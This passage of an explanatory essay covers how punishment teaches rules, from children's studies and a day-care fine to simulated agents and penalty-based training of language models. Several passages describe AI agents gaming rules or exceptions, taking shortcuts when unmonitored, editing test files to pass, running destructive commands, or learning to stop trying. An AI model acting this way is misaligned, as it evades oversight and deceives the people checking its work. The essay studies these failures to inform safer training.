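| After the experimenter took the toy away without a threat (11) | 7 | 4 | 0 |
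| 45 days after the mild threat (11) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 days after the severe threat (11) | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The third row is a control condition, which Aronson and Carlsmith added to check whether the severe threat had made the toy more attractive. It apparently had not, since the toy rose in 64% of cases both after the severe threat and with no threat, perhaps because the children had grown tired of the other four toys. The mild threat worked against this general rise. The difference between the two threats was highly significant at first (p < 0.003) but not after 45 days.

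The threats also differed in content as well as severity. The mild one consisted only of an adult's disapproval, while the severe one added an insult and the loss of the toys and the adult's company. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered. The same experimenter made the threats and recorded the rankings, so he knew which threat each child had heard.

Freedman's *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965) tested whether children would leave a toy alone, not just whether they liked it less. Children who had resisted a very desirable toy under a high or low threat got a second chance to play with it several weeks later, with the threat removed. The BCcampus textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* cites the study as evidence that the effect of a mild threat lasts for weeks. Freedman followed up only the children who had resisted,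 so the comparison is fair only if both threats stopped similar kinds of children. If the low threat had stopped fewer children, those it stopped might have been more obedient to begin with.

Self-perception theory instead holds that children work out what they like partly by observing what they do. A child who left the toy alone without much pressure concludes that it can't be very appealing, and need not feel any discomfort to do so. Both theories predict the result in the table. Dissonance researchers also came to think that the effect requires a sense of having chosen, as FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* recounts, and a severe threat leaves a child little choice.

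The effect may not extend to older children. Psych Web's *Psychological Reactance* describes a 1974 experiment by Allen and Allen in which preschoolers came to like a forbidden toy less, while fourth graders came to like it more. Aronson and Carlsmith hoped that mild threats might reduce aggression too, and cited studies in which parents who punished aggression severely had more aggressive children. But those studies report a correlation, and parents may punish severely because their children are aggressive.

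### Lying at a punitive school

All the children in the Harvard experiment obeyed, so it does not show what children do after breaking a rule. Victoria Talwar of McGill University and Kang Lee of the University of Toronto studied this by comparing three- and four-year-olds at two schools in West Africa. The children lived in the same neighbourhood, according to the University of Toronto press release *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011). Teachers at one school slapped pupils for wrong answers and spanked them for misbehaving, while teachers at the other used methods such as time-outs.

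The researchers told the children not to peek at a toy, left them alone with it, and later asked whether they had peeked. Of the children who had peeked, 94% at the punitive school lied about it, compared with 54% at the other school, according to Carol Church's summary for the University of Florida. The children from the punitive school also told more convincing lies. Talwar and Lee attribute this to fear of being hit, which may also have made lying feel justified.

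The explanation has a simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose that a child who admits to peeking receives a punishment of size B, and that a child caught lying receives B plus an extra L for the lie. If the adult sees through the lie with probability p, lying costs the child less on average than confessing when

p × (B + L) < B, or p < B/(B + L)

If L is 2 and the punishment for confessing is 10, the child does better to lie unless the adult detects more than 83% of lies. If the punishment for confessing is only 1, the figure falls to 33%. Trum, writing in McGill's *Reporter*, expresses the same idea from the child's point of view: "You might as well go for broke". A school that hits children equally hard for everything has an L of zero, which is the situation economists warn against when they recommend marginal deterrence.

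Talwar and Lee did not assign children to schools at random, so other differences could explain the result. Parents who choose a school that hits children may also hit them at home. With only two schools, differences in teachers or lessons could also explain the result. A related study by Talwar, Stephanie Carlson and Lee, described by McGill University, tested 63 older children at two West African private schools with contrasting discipline. The parents were mostly civil servants, professionals and merchants, which makes a large gap in wealth less likely. By first grade, pupils at the two schools differed in executive functioning, the abilities people use to plan and control their impulses. The researchers suspect that harsh discipline caused this difference, but the families could also have differed from the start.

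The 94% and 54% figures also cover only the children who peeked. If fear kept the more cautious children at the punitive school from peeking, those who did peek may have been bolder and more willing to lie.

A later experiment varied what adults told children instead of comparing schools. Talwar's team told each of 372 children not to look at a toy behind them, then left them alone for one minute. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work* reports that 251 (67.5%) peeked and that about two-thirds of those lied. More children admitted peeking after appeals to honesty than after threats of punishment. Pacific Standard's *Yes, Mom and Dad, I Lied Sometimes—But That’s All Your Fault* explains that some appeals presented honesty as the right thing to do and others as a way to please the adult. This is better evidence that the threat itself discourages confession, although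 a one-minute game with a stranger is very different from years at a school where teachers hit children.

### A fine for late parents

Punishment can fail even when nobody can hide the offence. Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (then about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. Parents paid the fine with their monthly bill, normally 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17, these centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the published counts.

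| Period | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine cancelled | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Assuming each child needed one pick-up a day, the share of pick-ups that were late rose from about 5% to 11%. The average number of late pick-ups fell to 6.5 in the first week of the fine, then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks.

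One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not mention lateness, so parents might have feared that coming late too often would lead to something serious, such as losing the place. From the notice, parents could infer that a 10-shekel fine was the worst that could happen. Suppose an extra late pick-up is worth 15 shekels to a parent, and losing the place would cost a month's fee of 1,400 shekels. The parent will be on time as long as the chance of losing the place seems higher than 15/1,400, or about 1%. Once the parent stops believing in that risk, coming late is worth 15 shekels and costs 10. This explanation fits the gradual rise in lateness, since parents could have been testing whether anything worse would follow. It also fits the continued lateness after week 16, because cancelling the fine gave parents no new reason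 to worry.

The other explanation relies on social norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. The fine turned the favour into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they want. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a third norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal, and that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

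The researchers support the idea of a changed relationship with another experiment, in which they paid people 60 shekels to take an IQ test. People offered an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than people who were offered none. A small payment, like a small fine, may change what people think they are taking part in.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the day-care result. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his conclusion that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results too easily.

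In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) responded by repeating the experiment over 18 weeks with managers who agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose at the six centres with a fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The new records covered individual families, and those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most. The same two researchers ran both studies, and a reader commenting under *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) noted that the replication seems never to have got beyond a rough draft.

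A fine had the opposite effect in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which from January 2013 fined parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) estimate in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96. The fine ranged from €1 to €10 per quarter-hour, depending on the family's income. The town also threatened to exclude the children of persistent offenders, but did not say when it would do so. It had developed the scheme over a year with a group that included parents, and its letters to families emphasised the burden on staff.

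Both explanations from Haifa fit this result. The threat of exclusion kept parents unsure of the worst that could happen, and the letters presented lateness as a wrong done to the staff instead of a service for sale. The fine was also larger for most families. Since the town introduced all these measures together, the figures do not show how much each contributed.

The study also had no control group, and only 11 of the centres had usable records for 2012. In those centres, late pick-ups from January to May fell from 271 to 157. Three of the 11 recorded an increase, but they were among those that had reported the fewest late parents in 2012, when record-keeping was lax. If centres under-reported lateness that year, the true fall was larger than the estimate. Lateness was also rare in Asnières to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, so the norm against it may have been stronger there than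 in Haifa.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, turned the Haifa study into an online survey that asked people how they would behave in the same situation. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves and did not change their moral view of it in the way Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. This counts against the idea that fines generally lead people to treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid. It is weaker evidence about Haifa, where parents' behaviour changed over several weeks of real pick-ups and lateness also fell slightly at first after the fine was introduced.

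### Approval as reinforcement

The parents in Haifa already knew that they ought to be on time. How people acquire such norms is a separate question. Gelfand, Nunn and Gavrilets (2024) reviewed the research on it and report that the disciplines involved work largely in isolation. In *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, Cadenas (2023) argues that approval and disapproval transmit norms through the same process of reward and punishment by which animals learn.

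Cadenas first argues that learning from disapproval is safer than learning from experience. A child who learns about poisonous mushrooms from experience may die, whereas a scolded child is only upset. Experience can also be hard to interpret. A crop may fail because of the farmer's technique, the seed, the soil or the weather, and the farmer finds out months later. An experienced neighbour can object while the farmer is still planting, which largely solves the credit assignment problem. Cadenas also argues that being sensitive to approval is itself beneficial. People in mobile foraging groups own little, so a good reputation may be worth more to them than anything they own.

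Both arguments need some protection against deceit, because a neighbour with other interests could approve of bad farming. For this, Cadenas relies on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks human ancestors were hunting together by 1.8 million years ago. Everyone at a hunt can see who takes too much meat, and everyone has a reason to object. Parents then have a reason to teach their children to share, and children have a reason to listen.

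Cadenas proposes that infants learn to value approval by association. A contented parent usually means warmth, food and gentle touch, and an angry one means loud noise, so a child comes to value a parent's approval for its own sake. Unlike Byrnes's Approval Reward, this account does not require an inborn taste for approval.

The account explains how useless practices can spread as well as useful ones. For example, the Kantu of Kalimantan choose where to plant by watching birds. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks this helps them by making the choice random, since people otherwise tend to plant where it has just flooded, believing another flood is unlikely. Cadenas suggests that the practice survives partly because neighbours approve of people who consult the birds and disapprove of those who try something else, whether or not the birds predict anything.

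Cadenas presents this as a possible history and says that whether social reinforcement is strong enough must be tested with models and experiments. He also defines a norm only as a regularity in behaviour. By that definition, a group whose members behave well only around others still has the norm, so his theory does not address whether people keep it in private. He gives internal motivation a relatively small role and notes that the beliefs of people who leave cults can weaken once other members are no longer there to validate them.

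The opposing view is that children mostly infer rules from what adults explain and do. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, whose work Cadenas discusses, thinks human social learning is distinctive partly because people can pass on rules in words. What adults do also matters. UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* describes an experiment by Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver in which an adult lied to some of the children before a game where the children could peek. School-aged children who had heard the lie peeked and lied more often than those who had not, although nobody had rewarded them for dishonesty.

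The forbidden-toy results are also hard to explain by reinforcement alone. The experimenter never punished a child for touching the toy, and both threats worked the first time the children heard them. The children must have understood the threat and foreseen what would follow, though earlier reinforcement could still explain why they cared whether he was annoyed. The Haifa parents seem more to have learned by trial and error, since they came later week by week as nothing worse than the fine happened, but they too had read a notice and drawn conclusions from it. Cadenas allows for both kinds of learning, and these experiments give little reason to choose only one.

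### What the learners brought with them

The man who threatened the children in the Harvard experiment had spent several weeks playing with them at the school beforehand, so his annoyance probably meant more to them than a stranger's would have. The children also had a view of their own behaviour that they could revise, which both dissonance and self-perception require.

To lie about peeking, a child also has to realise that the adult does not know what happened and might believe something false. This ability develops with age, so the preschoolers in Hays and Carver's experiment may not have recognised that the adult had lied to them, which could explain why the lie made no difference to them.

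Before they saw the notice about the fine, the parents in Haifa already had beliefs about what the owner might do and what they owed a teacher who stayed late. Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine affected the parents' behavior by changing those beliefs, so they caution against comparing their result directly with older experiments on punishment, which rarely considered whether the learner was looking ahead.

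## Simulations in which agents learn rules from a referee or from one another

The children and parents in those studies already knew what an adult's annoyance or a notice about a fine meant. A simulated agent starts with only what its designer gives it, so simulations can help show what a learner needs to learn a rule from punishment.

### A rule-checking program as referee

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trained a program to play *Pac-Man* under a rule against eating ghosts. Eating a blue ghost earned 200 points, so the rule conflicted with maximizing the score. The grid was five squares by three, with one ghost that moved at random. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and each step subtracted 1.

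Neufeld wrote the rule indirectly, stating that Pac-Man must be benevolent, that eating a person is not benevolent, and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, then determined whether the rules forbade a given move in a given situation. Rules written this way can have exceptions, such as permission to turn right at a red light when it is safe, without a designer having to list every situation in advance.

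The referee can either penalise forbidden moves during training or block them when the agent tries to make them. The table gives the results of 1,000 test games played after 9,000 training games.

| Learner | Referee blocks forbidden moves in play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Penalised in training | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
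| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalised in training | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Blocking stopped the ordinary learner from eating ghosts but ruined its game, because it had learned a strategy that depended on being able to eat them. Neufeld compares this to a driverless car that discovers only at the gate that it may not cross private land, and has to turn back. A car that had learned the rule would have chosen another road at the start. Blocking did not always hurt performance, though. In a larger maze with two ghosts, it left the ordinary learner's win rate unchanged at about 91%.

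Although the referee noticed every violation in training, this amount of training did not make the penalised learner fully compliant. It still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Nearly all of these were avoidable, since the same learner ate only one when the referee also blocked forbidden moves.

### Subtracting violations or putting them first

Neufeld compared two ways of combining the rule with the score. Both keep two sets of Q-values, one for the task and one that counts each violation as −1. The first method adds them together, with a weight w on violations:

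Q(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) + w × Q_rule(s, a)

The second gives the rule priority. The agent considers only the actions with the highest Q_rule, and uses Q_task to choose among them.

For the warehouse robot, the weight w acts as the penalty, so under the first method it must still exceed 8, or 40 if the overseer notices only one crossing in five. If the rule has priority, the robot chooses the corridor in both cases, however much the short cut would earn. Giving the rule priority removes the problem of choosing a penalty, because Neufeld proved that its size does not affect which policies comply best. However, if the robot can see that the camera is off, crossing has a rule value of 0, the same as taking the corridor. The robot then chooses by task value, so it can learn to take the short cut when it knows nobody is watching.

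On the small grid, both methods produced the same policy. In the larger maze, the agent that gave strict priority to the rule against eating ghosts stayed where it started, because it had no chance of breaking the rule there. Under strict priority, even a one-in-a-million risk of eating a ghost outweighs any score. The agent that added the values together kept playing, won 92% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for an ordinary learner.

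The larger maze also showed how a learner's inputs limit the rules it can learn. When Neufeld added permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, the agent went on avoiding both because its inputs counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. Once Neufeld gave it a separate input for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

The referee has trouble with rules about what to do after breaking another rule. Suppose the robot must stay out of the aisle, but must move slowly if it enters. Neufeld's method gives the same penalty for a slow crossing and a fast one, so a robot that crosses anyway has no reason to slow down.

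Agents can also exploit exceptions to rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on Neufeld's work, using a referee that weighs arguments from several stakeholders about whether a rule applies in the situation. Alcaraz warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the rules much as it might game a reward. For example, if robots carrying first-aid supplies were allowed through the aisle, the warehouse robot could pick up a bandage before every trip, and even a referee that saw everything would find no violation.

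### Learning what a group disapproves of

Many of the rules that people follow have no author and no official referee. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn such rules from who punishes whom. Each agent can fire a beam at others nearby. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards costs it 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Learning then works as follows:

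1. Whenever one agent has another in range, a shared record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that predicts from an image whether the group would disapprove.
3. An agent that fires gets a small bonus if its classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more, and a small penalty otherwise. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.
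4. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from these amounts plus the reward from the game.

The classifier can turn a weak pattern into a rule. Vinitsky and colleagues trained it with equal total weight on cases of firing and cases of holding fire, although firing is much rarer. Suppose agents meet grey and red neighbours equally often, and at first happen to fire at 3% of the grey ones and 1% of the red ones. Grey neighbours then make up 75% of the cases of firing and about 49% of the cases of holding fire. The classifier's estimated probability of firing at a grey neighbour is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.49), or about 60%, so firing at one brings a bonus. For a red neighbour the estimate is about 33%, so firing brings a penalty. Agents respond by firing at grey neighbours more often, which strengthens the pattern in the record.

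The researchers tested this in two games that require cooperation. In one, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of one colour grow faster the more of the field they cover, so all the agents gain if they settle on one colour. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can see which agents have stopped planting. In the other game, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up before apples will grow.

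Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in both games, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. They fired at least as often as ordinary learners, so the gain must have come from hitting different agents. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who did not, the classifier learned to support that behavior.

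In this design, an agent gets a bonus for enforcing the rule but no reward for keeping it. It complies only because it loses reward when it is hit. It has the same reason to comply as the robot that watches the camera, but its colour usually shows when it has broken the rule. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the colour to chocolate on the face of a child who has stolen a cookie.

The agents also had to stop learning what the group disapproved of, so the researchers froze the classifiers after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning, earnings in the pollution game rose early and then collapsed. This may be because nobody commits the offence once a rule works, so the agents no longer see the examples they need to remember it. Byrnes faced the same choice for his predictor of disapproval and leaned toward continued learning, which failed in this much simpler system.

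### Arbitrary rules as practice

An arbitrary rule can make a group worse off, as with the blue berries, but *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, reports a case where an arbitrary rule helps. Eight agents collect berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats are worth only 1 point each. The delay makes it hard for the agent to work out which berry poisoned it.

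Pink berries were then made taboo. Eating one marked an agent with a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. An agent that fired a punishing beam lost 20 points if its target was unmarked and gained 15 if the target was marked. The target lost 35 either way. In a further condition, eating a second, harmless kind of berry also left a mark.

Agents earned more with the taboo on pink berries than without it, although the group loses a net 20 points with every punishment. Punishment comes long before the poison takes effect, which makes the mistake easier to identify. Adding the pointless taboo raised earnings further. Köster and colleagues explain that enforcement is the same skill whichever berry is taboo, whereas agents have to learn compliance separately for each berry. A second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, and competent punishment makes both taboos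 easier to learn.

Agents may get little practice at first because of the payoffs. An agent that cannot yet tell marked neighbours from unmarked ones gains by firing only if more than 20/35, or 57%, of them are marked. If one taboo leaves 30% of neighbours marked, firing at random loses 9.5 points on average, so the agent learns not to fire. If two taboos leave 60% marked, firing gains 1 point on average, so the agent has a reason to keep firing. The 30% and 60% are invented, but *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), an earlier draft by the same team, reports that agents first learned to stop punishing unmarked neighbours.

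The benefit of silly rules comes from faster learning, so it may not last. The first version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reported better outcomes "in the middle stages of learning". The experiment also does not show how taboos arise, because the researchers chose the forbidden berries, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them.

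### Inferring rules from what others do

The agents in both studies start with no idea of what a rule is, and such learners need millions of steps to learn. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave their learner the idea in advance. The learner assumes that everyone around it follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests, and it has a list of 68 possible rules. When it sees someone pass up an easy gain, it judges a rule against taking that gain to be more likely. In a world of apple orchards and a river that needs cleaning, the learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. It learned most of them within 300 steps, without seeing any punishment.

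Suppose a newcomer to the warehouse thinks there is a 5% chance of a rule against using the aisle. It expects robots to take the corridor on 95% of trips if the rule exists and on 20% if it does not. Each corridor trip it sees multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The probability rises from 5% to 20%, 54%, 85% and 96%, so four trips are enough to pass the 95% threshold at which the researchers counted a rule as learned.

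To learn this quickly, the learner needs a good model of how the world works, a full view of everyone's actions and a list that contains the right rules. An agent that learns from images by trial and error also has to discover how to move and what a berry is, so the two step counts are for different tasks.

One of the five rules obliged a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and after 300 steps the learner gave this duty an average probability of only 40%. Suppose the learner expects payment 90% of the time if the duty exists and 10% if it does not, but the farmer pays on 4 of 10 occasions. Each payment multiplies the odds of the duty by 9 and each failure divides them by 9, so the ten occasions count 81 to 1 against it. If the learner knew that even a willing farmer succeeds only 40% of the time, the same occasions would count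 about 22 to 1 in favour.

The learner also believed in many rules that did not exist. With five rules in force, it found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty, so the learner never saw anybody move in those conditions.

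In another experiment, old agents died and new ones had to learn the rules from those who remained. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But duties tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each duty applied to only one role and newcomers had few examples to watch.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan separate learning what the rule is from wanting to keep it. They built in the wanting by subtracting points whenever an agent broke a rule it believed in. If the penalty were 30 points and the warehouse robot were 96% sure of the rule, it would expect to lose about 29 points by crossing the aisle, whether or not the camera was on. It would keep the rule in private because its designers had made it care about the rule, not because any punishment in the experiment had taught it to care.

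### NormGym: language models as newcomers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model, which has already read about many rules, can learn an unfamiliar one from the agents around it. The model enters a simulated café as a newcomer, alongside up to nine scripted agents, and has to complete goals such as ordering at the counter and leaving. The café has one hidden rule, chosen from 50 arbitrary ones. For example, customers may have to queue in a zigzag, move only on even-numbered turns, or leave by the door that matches their shirt colour. A red X appears for one step on anyone who breaks the rule. The newcomer earns 10 points for each completed goal and loses 20 when it breaks the rule.

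The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. It writes down what it thinks the rule is and can revise this at any time during those steps. At least one scripted agent ignores the rule, so there are violations to observe. After the 200 steps, the newcomer can no longer revise its statement of the rule, and it is tested in new situations where the shortest route always breaks the rule. It succeeds only if it completes both goals without a violation.

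| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rule well once the researchers stated it, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. People reached 88%, but this figure is based on the best performance on each of 25 rules. It shows that the tasks are possible but doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

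The models' statements of the rule improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that customers must stay at least a certain distance from members of other groups. It then saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a red X, and dropped it only when its own next move received one. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own moves.

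The prompts may explain part of this difference. They described the model's own punishments in words, while other agents' punishments appeared only as a red X in the picture. The model's record of recent steps also included its own punishments. A fairer comparison would describe every agent's punishments in the same way.

Like the Bayesian learner, the models tended to infer requirements that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% were neither part of the real rule nor implied by it. For instance, after correctly describing one queue, it added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. The models made most of their improvement in the first 50 steps but kept breaking rules and receiving penalties after that.

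Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule. Its accuracy on unfamiliar rules rose from 53% to 80%, but its success rate in the full test stayed at zero. Also training it to choose permitted moves raised its success rate to 13.7%, but the model still barely revised its beliefs after watching others.

The researchers also trained ordinary reinforcement learners from scratch, with a million steps for each rule. Without penalties, one type completed all its errands in the familiar café but followed the rule in only 6.7% of tests. With penalties for violations and collisions, its success rose to 8.0%, but its average score for completing errands fell from 100% to 10.7%, and it spent more than half its steps waiting. A 20-step errand with two violations scores 20 − 2 − 40 = −22 points, whereas waiting for all 100 steps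 of a test scores −10. A learner that has not worked out which moves are forbidden therefore does better by standing still, as Pac-Man did in the larger maze.

### What simulated sanctions leave out

In NormGym and in Neufeld's game, the program detects every violation, so an agent cannot learn that some go unnoticed. Agents in NormGym also gain little by breaking rules, since each step saved is worth only 0.1 points. Even if only one violation in 20 were detected, a short cut would have to save more than 10 steps to be worth the risk. A newcomer that passed every test might still take the short cut in an empty café if it had more to gain.

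The simulated agents have a clearer incentive to punish than people do. In Köster and colleagues' simulation, an agent earns 15 points for each correct punishment, whereas a worker who reprimands a colleague may get no reward and start an argument. Without this reward, agents would lose 20 points each time they shot another agent as punishment, and they would learn to stop. No agent would then enforce the taboo on pink berries.

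Real disapproval is also harder to recognise. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of drivers, who honk to complain about bad driving but also to warn of danger. A car that learned from honking would have to tell complaints from warnings before it could infer any rule. In the researchers' simulation, agents sometimes fire at a rival to get its berries, and the shared record counts that as disapproval too.

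## Training experiments on language models

Developers who train language models as agents face harder conditions than those in NormGym's café. Their models work on tasks where a forbidden step makes success more likely, and some violations are hard for any checker to recognise.

### Penalties that a program can check

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, consider an agent that telephones companies on a customer's behalf. Calling outside business hours, or calling someone who has declined contact, may help it settle a billing dispute sooner, so a reward for settled disputes cannot teach the agent to stop. Li and Shi keep that reward and add a penalty for actions that break fixed rules, such as a rule that the agent must read a file before overwriting it. A program checks whether a rule forbids the proposed action in the current situation, without using another model to judge it.

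Training compares a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt's *advantage* here is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail. If only the outcome counts, each attempt scores 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. If one attempt also edited the test file and lost 1 point for it, the average is −0.25, that attempt's advantage is −0.75, and each of the others has an advantage of +0.25. Training then makes the edit less likely, even though no attempt fixed the bug. If all four attempts had edited the file, the advantages would again be zero, because the model learns the rule from the penalty only when some attempts break it and others keep it.

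Li and Shi also apply the penalty only to the text of the offending action instead of spreading it over the whole attempt. This largely solves the credit assignment problem that the warehouse robot has when its overseer deducts points at the end of a shift.

The experiments tested the method on TerminalBench, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and it was penalized for destructive commands, such as those that delete a database. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

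| Average per episode | Reward for outcome only | Outcome reward plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in tasks solved was smaller than the variation between runs. The model took about three times as many productive actions as before, so it had not become passive. Violations fell from nearly one per productive action without the penalty to about one per 20 with it.

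However, a model that solves only a tenth of its tasks has little success to lose by giving up destructive shortcuts. Li and Shi acknowledge that they have yet to test the method on a highly capable model. Their simpler tasks in system administration and customer service are more informative because the models did learn to solve them. When trained on the outcome reward alone, the models broke a rule in nearly every episode. With Li and Shi's full method, models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters avoided violations in close to 100% of episodes and kept a high success rate.

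Both results depend on favourable conditions. The rules are what Li and Shi call *outcome-neutral*, meaning that following them does not decide whether the task succeeds. The warehouse robot's rule is harder to teach because the robot gives up 8 points on every trip by staying out of the aisle. The program also checks every action, so the model has no unchecked situations in which to learn an exception. If the same checks are used to impose penalties and count violations, the table omits any harm they fail to recognise.

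### How a penalty can teach a model to do nothing

In a separate experiment, Li and Shi trained a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step of a proof. One version lost points for every step that contained an error and earned nothing for finishing a proof. In all three runs, its success rate fell to almost zero. A model that attempts nothing makes no errors, so it gets the highest possible score. The warehouse robot would likewise stay in the loading bay if it lost points for entering the aisle but earned none for deliveries.

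Adding a reward for success helps only if the model succeeds often enough. Suppose the model earns 1 point for success, loses 0.1 for a violation, and commits one violation per attempt. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it averages 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 points per attempt, so it scores higher by not trying. At a success rate of 20%, it averages +0.1. Weak models on hard tasks are therefore the most likely to learn to stop trying.

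Badly chosen rules can have the same effect. On a benchmark in which the model acts as an airline customer service agent, Li and Shi penalised breaches of general rules, such as confirming something before making a risky change. Within a few rounds of training, the model stopped making such changes. Rules taken from the airline's own policy did not cause this collapse, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone. The model still did not understand which permitted change the customer wanted, and no general rule can supply that understanding.

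Li and Shi draw four design rules from these experiments:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can verify, and never the mere lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for the outcome as the model's main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the permitted alternative.
4. Make sure the model sometimes tries that alternative, and choose a target it cannot game.

One task shows why the fourth rule matters. To write to a protected file, the model first had to read an access list and request permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but did nothing. The untrained model never read the list, even when its instructions stated the rule, so reward had no correct behaviour to strengthen. Every method that used reward alone ended with no successes. After Li and Shi added a single demonstration, the model succeeded on every new task of this kind.

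The fourth rule also requires reliable detection. To test detection, Li and Shi replaced the rule-checking program with a judge, the same small language model as the agent. In one version the judge kept changing as the agent trained, and in another they froze it. Both versions caught every violation, and 94% of their flags were correct.

| Who decides on the penalty | Violations per episode | Tasks solved |
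|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | 0.38 | 33% |
| Judge that changes with the agent | 0.94 | 0% |
| Frozen judge | 0.93 | 0% |

Li and Shi attribute the judges' failure to their false alarms. That explanation seems incomplete, because random false alarms average out over many attempts. Even if a worker's brain signal were wrong 20% of the time, the corridor would still be the robot's better route. Another possible explanation is that the judges flagged almost every attempt. If 94% of attempts contained a violation, a judge that flagged everything would catch every violation and be right 94% of the time. But every attempt in a group would then get the same penalty, so the penalty would cancel out. The reported accuracy fits either explanation. Developers therefore need to know both how many violations a judge catches and how often it flags attempts that kept the rule.

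The success rate for the fixed rules is also less reliable than it looks. Its standard deviation over three runs is 47 points, the same as if one run had succeeded completely and the other two had failed completely.

### Training against a monitor

Fixed rules cannot identify every kind of cheating. For example, no simple check can determine whether a program solves a problem or only passes its tests. Developers therefore use trained models as monitors. Some of these monitors read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer.

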